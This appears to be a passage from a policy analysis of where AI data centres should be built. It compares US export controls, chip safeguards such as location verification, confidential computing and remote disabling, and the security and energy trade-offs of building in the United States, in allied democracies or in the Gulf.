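The new rule requires exporters and data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers, including through intermediaries. An operator cannot protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" under export control law includes awareness that something is highly likely, and it can be inferred when someone deliberately fails to look. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

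A customer that reached the new threshold with GB300s would pay about $1 million to $1.5 million a month at the Carnegie model's rental price. Any operator can afford to investigate an account of that size by asking for company records, tracing the source of the payments and comparing the customer's stated business with how it uses the chips.

Shell companies remain the main weakness. If one Chinese developer controls several, their combined use counts towards the threshold only if the operator realises they are connected. A customer that passes the check honestly can also resell its computing time. The rule covers such indirect access, but the operator may never learn of the resale.

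BIS wants host governments to help prevent evasion of its export controls. It says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This gives the UAE a good reason to stop G42 from renting chips to Chinese companies, but it doesn't protect Emirati dissidents, because a customer check for Chinese ownership would clear an Emirati police force.

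Enforcement also depends on political will. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 11 November, lawmakers wrote that the handling of Megaspeed raised "significant concerns" about the government's ability to enforce its controls.

### Caps on computing abroad and the senators' letter

The Diffusion Rule would also have limited how much AI computing power US companies could place abroad. A US company that wanted a general authorisation to build around the world would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could have placed no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group.

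A company with 5 gigawatts of capacity, roughly what Google had at the start of 2026, could have put at most 350 megawatts of it in the UAE. To fill a 1-gigawatt site there by itself, a company would have needed more than 14 gigawatts in total, nearly as much as the whole United States had at the time.

This would have helped protect against host leverage and military attack, because a company can usually absorb the loss of 7 per cent of its computing power. But the cap applied to each company's own chips, so a developer that rented from several cloud companies could have concentrated more of its work in one country. The cap also did nothing to prevent theft, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

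Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican colleague on the committee, tried to save part of this approach. In a letter on 31 July 2025, they asked Lutnick and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to keep provisions that encouraged companies to locate most of their computing power for frontier training in the United States, and to impose "robust security guardrails" on data centres overseas (Senate Banking Committee, *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio*, 2025).

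Senators Warren and Rounds also wanted restrictions on which models could run in data centres at home and abroad, according to Nextgov's *Senators call for robust security protocols over US-owned AI datacenters* (2025). As a warning, they cited semiconductors, solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, industries the United States once led. Senate Democrats had made a similar complaint in May, writing that the Gulf deals encouraged companies to move data centres "to the highest bidder". The letter from Warren and Rounds carried more weight because it was bipartisan and proposed specific rules.

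The administration took little from it in the rule of November 2026, in which BIS removed the country caps, the control on model weights and the authorisation programme for data centres. Gayed sees this as the end of an unworkable rationing system. Companies also no longer have to meet a federal security standard for model weights to get general access to chips abroad. The new customer checks address one of the senators' concerns, the misuse of exported chips, but do not protect the models that run on those chips.

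The day after the rule took effect, Trump threatened to tax data centres abroad. A tax might keep more training at home, as the senators wanted, but it would not secure the sites that companies still built abroad.

### Inspections

BIS inspectors can compare the chips at a site with the export records, examine locks and cameras, and ask for the customer list. They need the host government's permission to enter the country. In recent years BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, including one in Dubai who covers several countries.

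Inspectors do not have to check every chip. G42's 35,000 GB300s would fill about 486 racks of 72 chips each. If smugglers took 24 of those racks, about 5 per cent, and inspectors checked 50 of the 486 at random, the inspectors would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only five racks were gone, the chance would fall to 42 per cent, but repeated visits would soon raise it.

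This assumes that the inspectors choose the racks themselves and can tell a working one from a replica. They could check by giving each rack a calculation that only the real hardware could finish in time. The test would be harder to cheat if the inspectors brought their own equipment and did not announce which racks they would test.

Inspections are much less effective against renting, because the racks all stay in place. An inspector would need the operator's usage records, and even those might show only the name of a shell company.

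### Checking a chip's location

Location verification automates part of an inspector's job. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometres away.

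A chip in Shenzhen, some 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds to respond to a server there. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Ordinary network delays make the estimate of the chip's location less exact, but it only has to be good enough to distinguish the Gulf from China.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to help customers check where their chips are. The software helps an honest operator find stolen equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips.

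A compulsory location check could still fail. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, which would raise an alarm but not reveal where the chip had gone. A capable intelligence service might extract the secret key and use a small device in Abu Dhabi to answer in the chip's place. The check also has no effect on renting, because a rented chip stays where it should be.

### Encrypting models in use

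Companies routinely encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, but the weights are vulnerable while a chip is using them. Confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced for its AI chips with the H100, protects the weights then by decrypting them only inside a sealed part of the hardware.

The chip first sends the developer a signed description of its hardware and software. If neither has changed, a server in the United States releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights where neither the operator's staff nor other programs on the machine can read them. The same method can protect users' conversations. The developer can refuse to release the key the next time the model has to load, so it keeps some control over a site it cannot reach.

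This protection works well against hackers and bribed administrators, but less well against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are secure. With those keys, an attacker could also make Nvidia's protection appear to be on when it was off.

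Chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks, and in a Gulf data centre the host government is the attacker most likely to have physical access. Encryption would therefore have to be combined with cameras, sealed servers and guards whom the government could not easily replace. Even then, a site would probably fall short of SL5, the RAND security level meant to stop the most capable states.

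The model has to send answers out, and a fault in the software that handles them could also leak the weights.

### Disabling chips remotely

A chip with remote disabling would stop working if its maker or the US government withdrew permission. In the version that is hardest to block, the chip needs a new digital licence at regular intervals and shuts down without one, so a thief cannot keep it running by cutting its internet connection.

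This would make smuggling and seizure less attractive. It would also strengthen Washington's position in a dispute with a host, since installed chips could stop working within days or weeks. How long each licence lasts matters, because G42's 35,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. A government that seized them might nearly finish such a run under a monthly licence, but would get only about a fifth of the way under a weekly one.

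In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in its chips. Nvidia then said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. A stolen signing key could indeed let an attacker use such switches to shut down thousands of data centres at once, including American ones.

Gulf governments would also object. An Emirati ministry that ran its services on such chips would need Washington's permission every week, which might make Huawei's chips more attractive once they became available in large numbers. Remote disabling can stop the host from using the chips, but the company that lost the site still has to find computing power elsewhere.

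None of the published terms for the UAE or Saudi Arabia appear to require remote disabling, location verification or encryption of models in use, though the confidential licences might.

### Which safeguards reduce which risks

The table rates each safeguard on the assumption that Washington and the companies enforce it seriously. The safeguards protect least against military attack. Leaving aside air defences and concrete, only a cap on computing abroad helps, by limiting what a company can lose. Each safeguard helps at most a little against surveillance by a host that uses its own chips or rents them openly.

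| Safeguard | Theft and tampering | Smuggling | Renting by Chinese companies | Host leverage | Military attack | Misuse by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American operator | Some | Strong | Some | Little | None | Little |
| Customer checks | None | Some | Some | None | None | Little |
| Cap on computing abroad | Little | Little | Little | Strong | Limits the loss | Little |
| Inspections | Little | Strong | Little | None | None | Little |
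| Location verification | None | Strong | None | None | None | None |
| Encryption in use | Some | None | None | Little | None | Little |
| Remote disabling | Little | Strong | Some | Some | None | Little |
| **Risk that remains with all seven** | Physical attacks by a capable state | Small thefts | Well-hidden shell companies | Short shutdowns and pressure on staff | Drones and missiles | Surveillance that local law allows |

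## Building at home, in allied democracies or in the Gulf

Even strict safeguards leave some risks, so a company's choice of country still matters. People who have studied that choice mostly hold one of four positions: keep the most powerful sites in the United States, spread them among allied democracies, build in the Gulf under conditions, or build less. The positions overlap. CNAS, for example, wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, but it also supports secure data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

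### Keeping frontier sites at home

The main argument for building at home is control. No foreign government can raid an American site, cut its power or order its staff to hand over data, and the FBI can investigate a theft there. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, and Senators Warren and Rounds asked in 2025 for most frontier training capacity to stay in the United States.

Critics reply that the United States lacks the electricity. It may have more than the queues for grid connections suggest, because engineers size a grid for its busiest hours, which leaves spare capacity the rest of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could take on about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those sites reduced their demand for 1 per cent of the time. That is roughly what AI data centres worldwide are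 likely to use by 2030.

A 100-megawatt site that shut down completely for one per cent of each year, or about 88 hours, would lose about $24 million in revenue a year. Waiting an extra year for a grid connection would cost it more than $500 million. Instead of shutting down, the site could use batteries or move work elsewhere. But flexible demand would not shorten the wait for transformers or overcome a town's opposition to a data centre.

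### The compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to form a "compute coalition", a loose network with no central body. Governments would speed up their reviews of one another's investments, recognise one another's safety tests, and perhaps give members easier access to chips, so that companies would find it simplest to build in a democracy. They would accept some Gulf sites but warn against relying on them.

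The best argument for building in allied democracies is scale. The United States, its major allies and India together generated about 13,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, nearly three times the US total and more than China's 10,000. The allies, like the Gulf, also have long-term capital to invest. Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

The coalition's lead over China depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy. Total output is also a poor guide to how soon a new customer can get a grid connection, and many allies are slow to provide one. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for up to five "gigafactories" of around 100,000 chips each, but a year later construction had not started on any of them. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips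 in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December.

Other countries are trying to move faster. France has identified twelve sites with completed land permits, and four sites near power stations that it says could connect almost immediately. Britain hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut up to five years from the wait for a grid connection. Finland and Canada already come close to the United States in the Carnegie model.

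### Democracies as unreliable hosts

Building in a democracy also carries political and legal risks. Finnish authorities told Google to stop work in October 2026, and voters can replace a government that welcomed a project with one that opposes it. Brookings notes that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple, in secret, to give it access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal.

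Democracies sometimes take control of foreign companies too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended the order within weeks, after China restricted the company's exports. An American company has less to fear in the Netherlands than a Chinese one, but that depends on good relations between the American and Dutch governments.

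These cases differ from the danger in the UAE mainly because the company can do more about them. Apple could bring a legal challenge without relying on the government's goodwill. Democratic hosts are also more likely to block a project before it opens than to interfere with it afterwards, and a company loses much less if its chips have not yet arrived.

### Why allies doubt the United States

Some American allies worry about depending on the United States for much the same reason that Americans worry about depending on the United Arab Emirates. A country that rents AI services from American companies could lose access during a trade dispute or after a change in export rules, and it cannot stockpile those services in advance. In 2025 CNAS reported that even close allies were calling for computing power from other suppliers.

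Recent American policy has given allies reason to worry. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to Poland, a NATO ally. When Trump threatened to tax foreign data centres, his only example was in Finland. Such decisions make it risky for an ally to spend money and political goodwill on a site for American companies.

An American-run site on an ally's soil only partly solves this problem. The ally can tax and inspect the site but still needs American chips and updated models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the allies' worries understandable and suggest that Washington negotiate chip rules with its partners instead of imposing them. They think American technology remains indispensable, which is probably true for now. But allies are looking for other partners. France and the UAE, for instance, are planning a data-centre project worth more than $30 billion with money from the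 Emirati fund MGX.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025. It aims to unite trusted partners to compete with China over AI supply chains, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. It covers minerals, energy, chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven founding members and 25 signatories by August 2026. India signed in February, which Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes as part of a reset with Washington after a turbulent year. The EU followed in June.

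Pax Silica includes non-democracies such as Qatar and the UAE, which were the eighth and ninth countries to sign, according to the Hudson Institute. Its priorities also differ from those of the Carnegie proposal, which includes common rules for testing AI models. Nearly three dozen countries have signed a companion declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

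Pax Silica has so far had little influence on where companies build data centres. On 15 November 2026 ten members, including Qatar and the UAE, agreed to set up five working groups, one of them on technology security. The State Department has said it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, less than 1 per cent of the cost of Stargate UAE. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

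### Building in the Gulf under conditions

Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that demand for computing power is growing too fast for the United States and its closest allies to meet alone. He proposes building at home, with those allies and in the Gulf at the same time, and linking the sites into one network. He expects the Gulf to install 5 to 10 per cent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, and cites estimates of less than 5 per cent for the EU.

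Soliman was partly answering an article in which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy urged the United States not to move its AI to the Middle East. He replied that America's friendships with countries such as Canada and Finland are strong enough to survive if some data centres are built elsewhere, but that its influence in the Gulf could fade if China stepped in. His claim about allies looks weaker since Trump threatened the Finnish project. His claim about the Gulf depends on Chinese chips that Huawei cannot yet supply in large numbers, as Soliman largely accepts.

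Supporters of Gulf sites disagree about what conditions to place on building there. CNAS wants safeguards that would keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. Soliman, who also works for an advisory firm with a Middle East practice, cares more about speed. He wants Washington to name the Gulf states "trusted AI allies" and warns that strict export controls would delay construction.

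His paper appeared in December 2025, three months before Iran attacked the AWS sites. Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis had warned before the attacks that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical data centres. Licence conditions cannot remove that danger, because Iran is not a party to the agreement.

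Soliman also concedes that, while chips are scarce, each chip sent to the Gulf may mean one fewer for Europe. He suggests that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could one day build a factory in the Gulf. That would increase supply but put the factory within range of Iran's drones.

### How far Gulf electricity would go

The six Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India, 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. Soliman gives a slightly lower Gulf figure of 756. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, which allows data-centre plans to be compared with electricity output in the table.

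| Data centres running all year | Electricity used | Share of Gulf output in 2023 | Share of US output in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 9 TWh | 1% | 0.2% |
| Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW | 44 TWh | 5% | 1% |
| Emirati and Saudi plans, 11.6 GW | 102 TWh | 13% | 2% |
| AI data centres worldwide in 2030, 100 GW | 876 TWh | 110% | 20% |

The Gulf could therefore power the sites it has announced, but it could not replace the United States as the industry's main base. Soliman cites a forecast that the region will add 40 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2028. If those plants averaged a quarter of their maximum output, as solar farms in sunny places typically do, they would produce about 88 terawatt-hours a year. That would cover most of the Emirati and Saudi plans if air conditioning, desalination and new industry did not need it first.

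Gulf countries could send each other little power in an emergency. The link between their grids can carry at most 1.2 gigawatts, less than a quarter of what the full Abu Dhabi campus would draw.

### Building less, or more slowly

Many supporters of a moratorium, such as the national one Senator Sanders has proposed, worry about electricity bills and the environment, while others fear that AI will take people's jobs. Moving a data centre to Finland or Abu Dhabi would not address the concerns of someone who thinks companies are developing AI too quickly.

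Security is another argument for slower growth. Developers cannot yet protect their models from the most capable states, and every new site gives spies another target. A pause would give companies time to secure the sites they have. The United States would probably not lose its large lead over China in computing power within a year.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues object that a halt would give up the benefits of AI and cede ground to authoritarian competitors. They suggest that communities bargain with developers instead, for example by offering faster permits to companies that pay for grid upgrades. This could win over people who worry about their bills, but not those who object to the technology.

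A domestic moratorium would stop data centre construction in America without stopping Nvidia from making chips, so companies could install the same chips abroad. If Washington paused construction at home but kept approving exports to the Gulf, the most sensitive data centres might be built where they are hardest to protect. A pause would work better if the government also limited chip exports or persuaded other countries to join.

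### Capacity, speed, security and consent

| Option | Capacity | Speed | Security | Political consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at home | Large, especially if sites can cut demand at busy times | About 24 months in favourable states | Best legal control, but still vulnerable to foreign spies | Most Americans oppose a site nearby |
| Build in allied democracies | Largest in total, though much of it is hard to connect to | From about two years to 42 months | Courts limit the host, which still has its own legal powers | Residents can object and often do |
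| Build in the Gulf | Enough for announced plans, but not for most of the industry | About 22 months in peacetime | Weakest against the host government and missiles | Residents have little say |
| Build less | Smaller by design | Slow by design | Fewer sites to protect, if the chips do not go elsewhere | Popular in local votes, opposed by the industry |

City AM's *A Gulf Trade Agreement could accelerate UK data centre development* says projects in the Gulf can move at "lightning speed" partly because people there have fewer ways to push back. Moving a site from Ohio to Abu Dhabi shifts the noise and the demand for water and power to people who have not consented to the project and cannot vote against it.

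The coalition would have to win consent in every member country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope that spreading sites among allies will reduce opposition, since no country would carry the whole burden. This seems optimistic, because people mostly object to data centres near their own homes, however many are built abroad. Some projects under Pax Silica already face resistance. In the Philippines, indigenous communities and activists have formed a network to oppose the initiative (Rodriguez 2026, *Indigenous communities, advocates launch network opposing Pax Silica*).

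### The question Brookings asks

In August 2026 Brookings argued that, since many AI data centres are already abroad, the question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries and under what conditions, rather than whether data centres should ever go abroad. Assets are things worth stealing or damaging, such as model weights, training data or chips. The answer would depend on the host's laws, its relations with Washington, who owns and operates the site, and which weaknesses engineers or diplomats can fix.

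Brookings has not answered the question yet. It plans to publish a series of papers over nine months, until about May 2027, with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google builds data centres abroad, so it would probably prefer conditions on foreign sites to an outright ban. But Brookings says its publications represent only their authors' views, and the first paper describes the risks of foreign sites at length.

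### Three workloads and three hosts

The table applies the question to three workloads, assuming an American company operates the site. The answers are judgements based on the evidence so far, and the last column lists facts that would change them.

| Workload | Host | Judgement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | United States | Suitable | A long national moratorium |
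| Frontier training | Allied democracy | Suitable if security matches an American site's | A law letting the host demand model weights |
| Frontier training | UAE | Unsuitable for now | Encryption that withstands physical attack, along with lasting peace with Iran |
| Internal research | United States | Suitable | Evidence that allied sites are better protected |
| Internal research | Allied democracy | Suitable with carefully vetted staff | Signs that the host or its spies want unreleased models |
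| Internal research | UAE | Unsuitable | The same changes as for training, plus a severe shortage of capacity elsewhere |
| Serving nearby customers | United States | Suitable for most text | Laws that keep data in the customer's country, or more need for instant replies |
| Serving nearby customers | Allied democracy | Suitable | Data laws that conflict with American ones |
| Serving nearby customers | UAE | Suitable for less sensitive models, on a limited scale | A new attack, a theft or a demand for user data |

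Frontier training gains little from being in the Gulf. It does not have to be near users, and the UAE's head start over the United States is only about two months. An allied site makes more sense if American construction slows, but even after a one-year halt, American projects would be only slightly slower than British ones and still faster than those in South Korea or Germany. CNAS suggests Britain and Australia as partners for frontier AI because both already share military technology with the United States under the AUKUS pact. Australia would start almost from nothing because it had no large AI site known to be running in mid-2026.

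The case for going abroad is weakest for internal research. Doing it there exposes unreleased models and the methods behind them, and researchers constantly move code and results in and out of the site, which makes outgoing data harder to limit. Many experiments also need far fewer chips than a full training run, so a company can spread them over the sites it already has. Brookings counts computing for both research and training among the work most at risk overseas.

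**Serving nearby customers** is a reason to build abroad, because some services need fast replies and some countries require data to stay within their borders. But a site in Abu Dhabi cannot satisfy such a law in India or Europe, and it is too far from East Asia or Australia to shorten delays there. This therefore justifies a site large enough for the region's customers, and that may be much smaller than 5 gigawatts.

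For this workload, the choice of model matters more than the choice of chips. A company could limit the damage from a theft by running an older model in the UAE and sending only the few requests that need its newest model to Europe. Emirati officials might not accept that, since Larry Ellison promised them access to the most advanced models. Better encryption could make the compromise unnecessary. A Chinese model that matched the older American one would make the compromise less attractive to customers, but it would also make the American model less worth stealing.
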